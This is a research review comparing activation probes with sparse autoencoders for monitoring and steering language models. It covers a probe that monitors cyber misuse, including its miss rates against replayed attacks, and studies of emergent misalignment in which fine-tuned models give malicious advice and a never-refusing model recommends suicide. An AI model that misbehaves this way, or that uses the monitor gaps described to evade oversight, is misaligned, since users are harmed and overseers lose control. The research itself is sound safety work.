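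An agent that runs code and uses tools can work for tens of thousands of tokens, most of them harmless even when the user has bad intentions. A monitor trained only to detect whether a conversation contains harm somewhere may keep raising alarms after the model has refused. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* for Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI.

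A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation. A second step put each chunk through a fixed sequence of policy questions and followed more than one branch when an answer was uncertain. A chunk got a label only if every branch led to the same verdict. This produced over a million labelled training chunks from 52,387 conversations, some from real use and some from an automated attacker.

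The probe reads one layer of the model. At each token, a small nonlinear layer in the probe compresses 5,120 coordinates to 64, and a recurrent network updates a memory of 128 numbers that it carries through the conversation. The probe has about 350,000 weights, compared with about 5,000 for a linear probe on the same model layer.

Alfano and colleagues set the threshold to flag at most 5% of a deliberately challenging set of harmless validation conversations. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set, while Kimi K3, a large open model that graded each chunk against the written policy, caught 72.7%. Some of that lead must come from specialisation, because the probe had learned from a million examples of this labelling procedure and Kimi K3 had one attempt per chunk. At a stricter setting of 1%, the probe caught 65.0%. False alarms depended heavily on the traffic. At the 5%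 setting, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless test conversations but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

The memory mainly helped to locate the harm within a conversation. A probe without memory caught 83.3% of harmful chunks, but the two probes were much closer at identifying harmful conversations, at 92.7% without memory and 94.1% with it. With only 10,000 labelled chunks, they performed about equally well.

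The training labels made a larger difference. A recurrent probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones, while the same probe trained with one label per conversation scored 0.641. These scores are a version of AUROC limited to false-alarm rates below 10%, with 0.5 still meaning chance. However, the probe trained on conversation labels was slightly better at detecting harmful conversations as a whole.

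Results are likely to be worse in practice. Ambiguous chunks have no label, so they are missing from both the training and test data. Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam, and estimated that the probe would cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe, which still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. The comparison also didn't include a linear probe or an SAE, so it can't show how much accuracy either would have lost.

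Even a probe that adds little computation can slow the service. When the probe shared a processor with Beam and 64 people were using the model, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a separate processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%. In vLLM, a common serving engine, if one request has to wait for its probe, every request in the same batch waits too, as Khatri (2026) points out in *Undercurrent*, an open-source tool for running probes on live models.

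### The monitor that uses SAE latents

*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports the main counterexample. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. Goodfire could not train on real customers' data, so it trained detectors on synthetic messages in English and Japanese and tested them on real ones. The detectors read activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside Rakuten's main model, and label every token.

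Detectors built on SAE latents found more of the personal data in real messages than detectors built on raw activations, and Rakuten deployed the SAE detectors. In DeepMind's experiment on harmful requests, SAE probes had failed at this kind of transfer to data that differs from the training data. The result surprised Goodfire, which suggests several possible explanations: a larger shift between training and real data, a smaller dictionary than usual, labels for single tokens instead of whole prompts, and text in a language that Llama handles less well. In a separate comparison by language on synthetic data, the SAE had no advantage in English.

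The choice of classifier may explain part of the SAE detector's advantage. Goodfire's best simple classifiers combined many decision trees, both for SAE latents and for raw activations. A tree splits on one input at a time, which suits latents better than raw coordinates. Attention probes, which take weighted sums, transferred better from raw activations than the trees, but still worse than the SAE detector, so the choice of classifier can't be the whole explanation.

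A much smaller language model, fine-tuned for the task, found as many items with exactly the right boundaries as the SAE detector did, and more items when partial matches are counted. Goodfire argues for probes on the grounds that once Llama is running, a new detector costs very little to add. But Llama runs only for the monitor, whereas Anthropic's monitors use activations that its model produces anyway. SAEs may not reliably do better on personal data either. The show notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with two Goodfire employees, list it among the tasks on which SAE latents sometimes do worse than raw activations.

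### Reasons other than accuracy

The spread of probes shows that readouts of raw activations are accurate enough to be useful and need little enough compute to run on everything. It is much weaker evidence that SAEs would have done worse. Cunningham and colleagues mention SAE classifiers only as related work, and the Gemini study doesn't test them. Four of the Gemini researchers had worked on DeepMind's earlier comparison, which gave them good reason to leave SAEs out, though it concerned a different task. Tillman and Mossing had recommended SAE probes over raw-activation probes for monitors with little compute to spare, but their raw-activation probe used only the last token.

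SAEs also need much more compute than probes, which gives developers another reason to avoid them, particularly if they want to read every layer. Encoding one activation of width 4,096 into 16,384 latents takes about 134 million operations, some 350 times as many as Anthropic's kind of probe but only a sixtieth as many as a classifier with 4 billion parameters. An SAE on one layer would therefore be practical, but SAEs on all 46 layers would take about 6 billion operations per token, nearly as many as the separate classifier that the probe is meant to avoid. A developer would also have to train new SAEs for each new model, whereas refitting a probe is quick once the labelled conversations exist.

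The evidence for strictly linear probes is narrower than the evidence for probes in general. Anthropic's probe is linear, but the Google and Reflection AI designs are not, and Alfano and colleagues describe a recent OpenAI design that also puts a small neural network before its pooling step. All of them learn from labelled examples and read raw activations. Goodfire itself has since used simpler tools for a different problem, reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes finding the signal with a difference of means on simple synthetic code examples and training activation probes to detect it.

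## Case studies of discovery without labels

All of these monitors look for something their developers could name in advance. The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows beforehand what to look for. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues use this difference to explain why results on SAEs conflict. They argue that the disappointing results come from tasks like detection and steering benchmarks, where the researcher specifies a concept and the method acts on it, and that SAEs are especially powerful for discovering unknown concepts. For example, a researcher might ask what makes people click on a headline, and the SAE supplies a long list of candidates to test.

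An "unknown" idea here can be a familiar one whose relevance the researcher doesn't know beforehand. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it attracts clicks. The researcher usually has some labels, such as click counts, and lacks only a label for the idea to be discovered.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some critics consider known concepts the more important problem, and that SAEs may still prove useful for working with them. A more serious difficulty is that PCA, topic models and a language model that reads the texts also produce candidate concepts. A discovery made with an SAE is therefore evidence for SAEs only if a simpler method would have missed it. Researchers have checked this in some cases but not others.

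### Faulty datasets

When Smith and colleagues at DeepMind prepared their data on harmful requests, they looked at the latents that differed most between the harmful and harmless prompts. A latent for question marks was one of the best at separating the two. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone unless they had read through the data.

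Removing such differences from the data presumably also improved the linear probe, so the probe's higher score is partly due to the SAE.

Smith and colleagues did not test a simpler method of finding the flaw, but they expected one to work because Kantamneni and colleagues had tried such a method on two other datasets. In one, the task was to tell ChatGPT's writing from people's. A latent that fired mostly on punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, which led the researchers to check how the texts ended. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that the tokens it scored highest were also punctuation.

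The other dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent appeared to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the labels did look ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression could also identify mislabelled sentences.

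The latent classified mislabeled sentences correctly more often than the probe did. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because classifying those sentences correctly means disagreeing with their labels, which random guessing would do half the time. The two were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the latent must have made more mistakes on the correctly labeled ones.

In both datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found the problem with the SAE first, so they already knew what to look for when they read the probe's highest-scoring texts. This makes the probe's success less impressive. They also point out that a probe combines everything it has learned into one score, so its top texts may reveal only the strongest cue, while an SAE can list several cues separately. Public SAEs are also convenient because descriptions of their latents are already online. Since the aim is to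 examine the data, the SAE doesn't have to belong to the model that will use the data. Someone preparing data for a large model could check it with a public SAE for a small one.

### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for cases where no clean data is available, and tested it on short professional biographies. The classifier has to tell nurses from professors, but in its training data every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man, so the labels fit gender as well as they fit profession. In the test data, gender and profession are unrelated.

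SHIFT estimates which latents most affect the classifier's accuracy. A person then inspects each one and decides whether it is relevant to the profession. For example, they would reject a latent for female pronouns and keep one for hospital vocabulary. The researchers set the rejected latents to zero and can then train the classifier further on the same biased data.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports a much simpler alternative, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biographies and training an ordinary probe on what remains. The results below are for Pythia-70M, with accuracy in percent. The last column gives the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession.

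| Classifier | Accuracy on balanced test data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data, no correction | 63 | – |
| SHIFT, removing 55 latents | 88.5 | 76 |
| Removing only the 10 latents from the embedding layer | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Removing only the other 45 latents | 84 | 58.5 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93 | – |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 4 | 86.5 | – |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
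| Trained on balanced data | 93 | – |

The embedding layer looks up each token separately, before the model combines information across tokens. Latents there can only represent individual words or pieces of words. Removing ten of these latents achieved most of SHIFT's effect, so in this task the SAE largely did what deleting words could do more simply.

The comparison favors word deletion slightly less than its best result suggests. SHIFT used a probe on layer 4, where deletion reached 86.5%, well short of SHIFT with further training. Deletion matched SHIFT only at layer 1, and without balanced test data there was no obvious way to know that layer 1 was better. However, the task hardly requires a language model's internal computation. With another model, a probe on the token embeddings alone reached 92.7% after the gendered words were deleted.

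Researchers still use this test. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that roughly matches SHIFT on three models while using fewer latents and running much faster. The efficiency gain is real, but a result on these biographies provides little evidence about whether anyone needs the latents.

### Two lessons from good baselines

Samuel Marks, the SHIFT paper's first author, agrees that word deletion can match SHIFT on this task. He concludes from results of this kind that the task was easier than researchers thought, so success on it was weaker evidence for SAEs than it had seemed. He also concludes that interpretability beats other methods on fewer tasks than researchers thought, which makes interpretability as a whole a less important line of research.

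The weight each lesson deserves depends on the baseline. Reading the texts on which a probe scores highest is arguably interpretability too, so its success is mostly evidence for using a simpler interpretability technique instead of SAEs. Deleting pronouns doesn't require looking inside a model, so its success counts against interpretability as a whole. Marks also counts ordinary linear probing as non-interpretability when the probe is only a classifier and nobody examines its direction. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, he asks researchers to show applications where their methods beat such baselines "in a fair fight".

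Marks was impressed that SHIFT could remove the gender cue from the biographies without any labelled data that separated gender from profession. He does not regard the biographies as mainly a test of discovery, and doubts that interpretability is needed to notice the cue. He has harder cases in mind, such as distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its human evaluator believes. If the two behave identically in all the available data, there are no examples from which a probe could learn the difference and no words to delete. The word-deletion result made him less confident that SHIFT would work on such a case, but it doesn't affect the argument that such a case requires something like SHIFT.

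The argument's weak point is that such cases may not be common. A developer with the time and money for this kind of interpretability could often use them to collect examples that distinguish the two explanations. The most useful next test would be one where such examples are difficult to collect. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* suggests removing irrelevant cues from a deception probe, or making a reward model less likely to give flattery high scores.

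### The persona behind emergent misalignment

OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment is a better example of discovery, because one could not guess its result from the training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, when a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

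The researchers wanted to know what had changed inside the models. They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the original GPT-4o's activations, in four steps:

- They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour, and computed how much each latent's average activation had risen.
- They kept the 1,000 latents that had risen most and steered the original model with each.
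- They tuned the steering strength for the 40 that caused the most misalignment, and kept the ten strongest.
- They read the texts on which these ten were most active.

The strongest latent was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and, in chat data, on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without scruples. Wang and colleagues called it the toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm and satire. The researchers propose that the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that acting as an immoral one makes bad advice easy to predict. Adding the toxic persona also lowered the original model's prediction error on all the bad-advice datasets, which is consistent with this explanation.

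The first step computes a difference of means on latents instead of raw activations. The same calculation on raw activations would probably also have found a usable direction. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, published at about the same time, that took the average difference in activations between aligned and misaligned answers. Adding that vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models better behaved.

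It is less clear that the vector would have suggested a persona. A difference of means has no description, though researchers could have looked for one by ranking ordinary texts by their score along the vector, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with their probe. They could also have got the idea without looking at activations, because when Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models to give bad answers, a "bad boy persona" or a similar character appeared in some of the models' written reasoning. This clue would not be available for a model that doesn't reason in writing.

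The SAE helped most clearly by separating several influences that a single average would have combined. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, which increased when steering with a sarcasm latent. Models trained on obviously bad advice activated the sarcasm latents more, and those trained on subtly bad advice activated an understatement latent. Soligo and colleagues also found vectors for particular kinds of misalignment, but they had to choose the kinds first.

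Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with the SAE than with simpler methods. Their account is useful because they tried both, but they give no figures. They also say that their audit was fairly easy, since they already knew about the misbehaviour and had prompts that produced it. To test the method without those prompts, they repeated the first step on examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd. An auditor reading the top 100 descriptions might well have noticed them, but could not have checked their effects without some measure of misalignment.

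The toxic persona latent may also give early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues don't give the corresponding figures for a difference of means, which could be monitored the same way with much less compute.

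After earlier work had suggested personas, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied them with linear methods and no SAE. Nadaf had Qwen2.5 14B read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf averaged these differences over each answer and used singular value decomposition to find their four main directions.

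Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, giving bad advice, so it had nothing to generalise from. Nadaf also chose the contrast between reckless and cautious speakers in advance, so the study shows that a linear method can be used to test the persona explanation, but not that researchers could have found the explanation with one.

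Researchers who still use SAEs have also shifted from discovery to looking for a known target. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranks latents by how much fine-tuning changes them and keeps the top 200 in each direction for each subject. The researchers then choose among these by hand, giving priority to latents whose descriptions mention jailbreaks, toxic content, deception or sarcasm. Earlier work had already identified these kinds of latents.

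### Hypotheses about texts and models

The best comparison with other methods comes from social science rather than safety. In a 2025 study described by Peng and colleagues, Movva and colleagues looked for concepts that predict an outcome, such as how much engagement a headline gets or which party a congressional speech comes from. They trained an SAE on embeddings, vectors that summarise whole texts, and selected the latents that best predicted the outcome. A language model then described each latent, giving hypotheses such as "headlines about protests get more engagement".

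Movva and colleagues compared the SAE with several alternatives: selecting entries of the raw embeddings, prompting a language model for hypotheses, topic models, and counts of short phrases. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than any of them, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva is also one of *Position*'s two lead authors, and so is not a neutral party, but the baselines were reasonable.

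An SAE's errors do less harm in discovery than in a monitor. Once researchers have formed a hypothesis from a latent, they can have people or a language model label the texts for that concept and test the hypothesis directly, without the SAE. The test will usually show if the latent's description was wrong or the latent missed half the examples. But it can't reveal an important concept for which the SAE had no latent.

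Researchers have applied the same method to models and their training data. Peng and colleagues report that SAEs revealed a pattern in one dataset of human preferences between AI answers: people chose toxic answers unusually often and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer would want to know this before training a model on those preferences. But SAEs' advantage over a language model that reads the texts may not carry over to such uses, since the two did about equally well in Kempf and colleagues' comparison of models.

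Ordinary testing can also reveal problems that developers did not know about. Wang and colleagues found one in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained never to refuse and used for internal evaluations. The model sometimes recommended suicide to users who asked harmless questions about problems in their lives. These answers accounted for about half of its 7% score on the misalignment test, so they could be detected without an SAE.

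The case for SAEs is stronger when a model's answers give no hint of what caused them. Peng and colleagues cite as an example work by Lindsey and colleagues on how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active when the model had finished the first line, which suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme before writing the second. Experiments that changed the activations confirmed this. A linear probe could test for such planning, but only after somebody had thought to look for it.

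*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in comparing an SAE's discoveries with both PCA and linear probes. It examines a model that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents and required each proposed interpretation to hold up on new data and among events matched for other properties, such as total brightness. They also repeated the analysis with separately trained SAEs.

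The strongest latent responded to bright events with little noise, and similar latents appeared in all four training runs. PCA found much the same pattern without labels. It represented clean, bright events and dim, noisy ones as opposite ends of a single direction, while the SAE had separate latents for them. This direction was only the tenth principal component, so someone who inspected just the first few would have missed it. Linear probes recovered more of the information. For example, they predicted the model's own errors with an AUROC of 0.925, although no single latent passed the tests for error prediction.

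The SAE also produced candidates the physicists had not asked for, including latents that varied smoothly with the direction a particle came from, but none passed the matched tests.

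## Measured predictors of success for a single direction

Several studies have looked for measurements that predict whether one direction will be enough to detect or steer a known concept, testing dozens of behaviours or concepts. Most of them concern steering with a difference of means, and there is less evidence about detectors.

### Behaviours that resist steering

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the effect of steering varies from prompt to prompt. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of which test for a single trait, such as willingness to accept a change of goals. Each question has two answers, only one of which shows the trait. They computed a difference of means from the activations at the two answers, added it at seven strengths, and fitted a line to the gap between the model's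 scores for the two answers against the strength. They call the slope of this line the steerability.

Steering hardly changed many behaviours. For several, it had the wrong effect on almost half of the prompts. Largely the same behaviours were easy to steer in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, with a rank correlation of 0.77. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.) Success therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour and its examples than on the model, though two models are a small sample.

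Some of the variation came from the question format. For some behaviours, the vector worked better when the desired answer was option A, and for others when it was option B, even though the training examples used both letters equally often.

### Agreement among the examples

A difference of means is the average of the differences within each pair of answers. Suppose there are three pairs, and each difference has length 5. If the differences are (5, 0), (4, 3) and (4, −3), they point in roughly the same direction, and their mean is (4.33, 0), which has length 4.33. If they are (5, 0), (−4, 3) and (−4, −3), they mostly cancel, and their mean is (−1, 0), which has length 1 and points in the opposite direction to the first difference.

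The average cosine between the differences and their mean is 0.87 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. When all the differences $\delta_i$ have the same length, this average depends only on how much of that length survives averaging:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \cos(\delta_i, \bar\delta) = \frac{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert}{\lVert \delta_i \rVert} .$$

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed this average cosine for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B, with 250 pairs each. Behaviours with a higher average had larger steering effects and fewer prompts where steering had the opposite of the intended effect. The share of such prompts ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours and was about a third overall.

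Low agreement has two possible causes, and more data fixes only one of them. If the differences vary randomly around a true direction, and a typical one has cosine $c$ with it, the mean of $n$ differences has a cosine of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1/c^2 - 1)/n}} .$$

With $c = 0.5$, ten pairs give 0.88, but with $c = 0.2$ they give only 0.54, and reaching 0.90 takes about 100 pairs. In Braun (2026), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same behaviours, vectors from 150 pairs usually had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. The 150 pairs were among the 500, which raises the cosine slightly. The vectors had largely stopped changing by 250 pairs, yet many prompts still moved the wrong way. For those behaviours, the problem is more likely that no single direction fits all the examples than that there were too few pairs.

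Part of the disagreement may come from the answer letters. If the desired answer is A in one pair and B in the next, the effect of the letter enters the two difference vectors with opposite signs. It cancels in the mean but lowers the cosines, so a low score may partly mean that the trait has a small effect compared with the choice of letter.

Braun and colleagues also measured how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction. Their index is the distance between the group means divided by the typical spread within a group,

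$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}} ,$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's scores. For Gaussian scores, a $d'$ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92. Behaviours with a higher $d'$ were easier to steer, and those that steered worst had heavily overlapping groups.

In the thesis, logistic regression separated the groups almost completely even for behaviours that steered badly, but Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifier. Each activation has 4,096 entries, and a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points in a space that large, even if their labels are random. The separation is therefore little evidence that these behaviours are easy to detect.

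Rewording the training prompts did not help much. Braun and colleagues tried seven versions, with and without instructions and worked examples. The cosine similarity between the resulting vectors was sometimes as low as 0.07, but the vectors steered about equally well on average and tended to fail on the same behaviours.

### The size of the shift

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six newer models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

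$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_-)} ,$$

which divides the squared length of the difference of means by the total variance within the two groups. Across datasets and layers, its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. The average cosine did nearly as well. The ratio still had a correlation of 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai removed the average differences between datasets, so it can also help in choosing a layer for a given behaviour.

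These correlations probably overstate how well the ratio measures the quality of a direction. Steerability here is the effect per unit of steering strength, and the vectors were not rescaled to a common length. At the same nominal strength, a vector of length 4.33 pushes the activations more than four times as far as one of length 1, so some of its larger effect comes from length alone. On the persona datasets, the ratio predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone in five of the six models, which suggests that length does not fully explain the correlations. Vector length has less influence on the measure Braun and colleagues used, the share of prompts that move the wrong way.

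Bhattarai and Alhanai also made synthetic activations with a known concept direction. In these activations, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction, and almost no correlation with how much the concept directions overlapped. The strong correlation was to be expected, because they varied the gap between the two classes, and a wider gap raises both the ratio and the match.

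Tan and colleagues suggested that a behaviour might resist steering because the model treats it as several separate behaviours. None of these studies counted those separate behaviours directly. The closest measure is the intrinsic dimension of the individual differences, an estimate of how many independent ways they vary. It predicted steerability poorly, and the correlation was negative for personas but positive for safety and truthfulness.

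### Alignment with the model's output

Agreement among activations doesn't guarantee that later layers will use the direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested for this by applying the logit lens to the activations at each layer and measuring the share of prompts for which the lens gave the correct next word. Billa compared the highest share across layers, used as the predictor, with the largest increase in a target word's probability that steering could produce.

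Across 24 pairs of answer classes in five models, the rank correlation between how well the logit lens could read a concept and how well steering worked was 0.86 to 0.91. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, steering towards a particular continent raised the target's probability by 0.77, while steering on concepts about odd and even numbers, which the logit lens could barely read, usually changed it by less than 0.01. A small model can screen concepts for a larger one, since scores from Qwen 2.5 1.5B predicted steering in Llama 3.1 8B with a correlation of 0.85.

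Much of this correlation comes from concepts for which both logit-lens accuracy and the outcome are near zero. Among concepts with a logit-lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in three others. Billa had also matched the 24 pairs for format and number of examples. In a comparison of less uniform tasks, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. Both the predictor and the outcome concern a single next word, so it is unclear how far the method extends to flattery or deception.

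The accuracy of a logistic regression probe did not predict which layers steering would work at. The probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of the model tested, including early layers where steering had no effect.

Billa suggests that SAE latents may be most useful when a small neural network can read a concept from the activations but the logit lens cannot. Nobody has tested this, and the latent would still have to supply a better vector than the difference of means.

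### The kind of concept

A description of the concept alone would be a convenient predictor of success. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 concepts at each of three levels in three small models. The lowest level covered surface features such as emojis or capital letters, the middle level things like asking a clarifying question, and the highest level personas and topics.

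Surface features were the hardest to steer. Steering with a difference of means succeeded in 9% to 12% of attempts at the lowest level, 21% to 30% at the middle level and 20% to 27% at the highest. The rates are low partly because they average over every steering strength tried, including many that were far too weak or too strong.

A concept's abstractness doesn't reliably predict whether a single direction will work. In Xie's experiments, an activation difference almost always produced lower-case text or valid JSON. Xie contrasted prompts with and without the instruction, while Fan and colleagues used written examples of the concept, so the contrast set may matter more than how abstract the concept is.

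Fan and colleagues had more success with a predictor that uses the start of a steered answer. They generated up to six tokens with steering, compared the activations with those from an unsteered pass over the same text, and trained a classifier to predict whether the full answer would be under-steered, successful or over-steered. On 30 concepts left out of training, the classifier's average F1 over the three outcomes was about 0.72. When they used it to choose which steering strengths to try, they found a successful one about 98% as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

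### Crowded directions in an SAE

How well an SAE latent steers may depend partly on the other latents in its dictionary. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how crowded each latent's direction is by averaging its cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours. They also found the smallest strength, from a fixed list, at which adding the direction raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The table gives the rank correlation between crowding and that strength, among latents that reached that increase.

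| Model | Layer | Latents in the SAE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 16,000 | −0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 16,000 | −0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 16,000 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 65,000 | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 16,000 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 | 16,000 | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 131,000 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 131,000 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18 | 33,000 | about 0 |

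In Gemma, latents in crowded areas usually needed a smaller push. The relationship was weaker in Llama and absent in Qwen, where the latents that never reached the target were, if anything, in more crowded areas. Even in Gemma, crowding could only roughly rank latents by how strong a push they needed, not predict the strength.

Khan and colleagues' explanation is that pushing along one direction also pushes along its neighbours. In the 9B model, the neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as the neighbours of hard-to-steer ones. If so, neighbours help by promoting the same behaviour, and crowding alone might not help steer behaviours other than refusal, the only one tested. The same neighbours could also cause side effects, which Khan and colleagues did not measure.

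Computing crowding requires only the SAE's weights, but the researchers had already used prompts and test interventions to select latents relevant to refusal. The result therefore applies to ranking candidates within such a set. It doesn't show that crowding can find good latents in a whole dictionary, or that any of them would steer better than a difference of means.

### The number of labelled examples

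A developer may have thousands of examples of ordinary behaviour and only a few of misbehaviour. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tested this situation by detecting spam emails with Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers on the MASK benchmark with Llama 3.3 70B. It compared probes trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with probes trained on the same few positives and all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

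The table gives the average gain from the extra negatives for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Test | AUROC gain, 1–10 positives | Recall gain, 1–10 positives | AUROC gain, 50–150 positives | Recall gain, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
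| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives probably help the probe learn which noise to cancel. This may explain why the benefit disappeared on text messages, where the noise probably has a different structure.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also used a language model to generate more spam from the real examples. Doubling the positives with this synthetic spam helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but increasing them ten or twenty times usually reduced accuracy, apparently because the probes learned the language model's style. Larger models tended to need fewer positives, though not every increase in size reduced the number needed. Spam is an easy concept for these models, so the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

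### What can be checked in advance

The predictors differ in what a researcher needs before using them.

| Predictor | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Level of the concept | A description of the concept |
| Crowding of a latent's direction | The SAE's weights and a set of relevant latents |
| Agreement, separation and signal-to-noise ratio | A contrast set, but no steering |
| Logit-lens accuracy | Prompts with known one-word answers, but no steering |
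| Activations during the first few steered tokens | A short steered run, and a classifier trained on labelled results for other concepts |

For steering, agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio are the most useful first checks, because they take almost no extra work once the contrast set exists and have worked on the most models. They don't show whether the vector will still work under different instructions. Tan and colleagues found that vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, but the rank correlations were weak, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. This dependence on similar behavior is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to make it do something it would not otherwise do.

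For detectors, nobody has reported a comparable check that predicts transfer without labelled data from the new setting. Transfer should depend on how widely the evidence is spread across tokens and whether concepts appear in new combinations, but these studies did not test either as a predictor. A small labelled sample from the new setting can be used to measure how well a detector transfers and to improve its performance there. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports a mean AUROC of 0.91 for its best probes on new datasets, which rose to 0.94 with 32 labelled examples from the target data and above 0.97 with 256.
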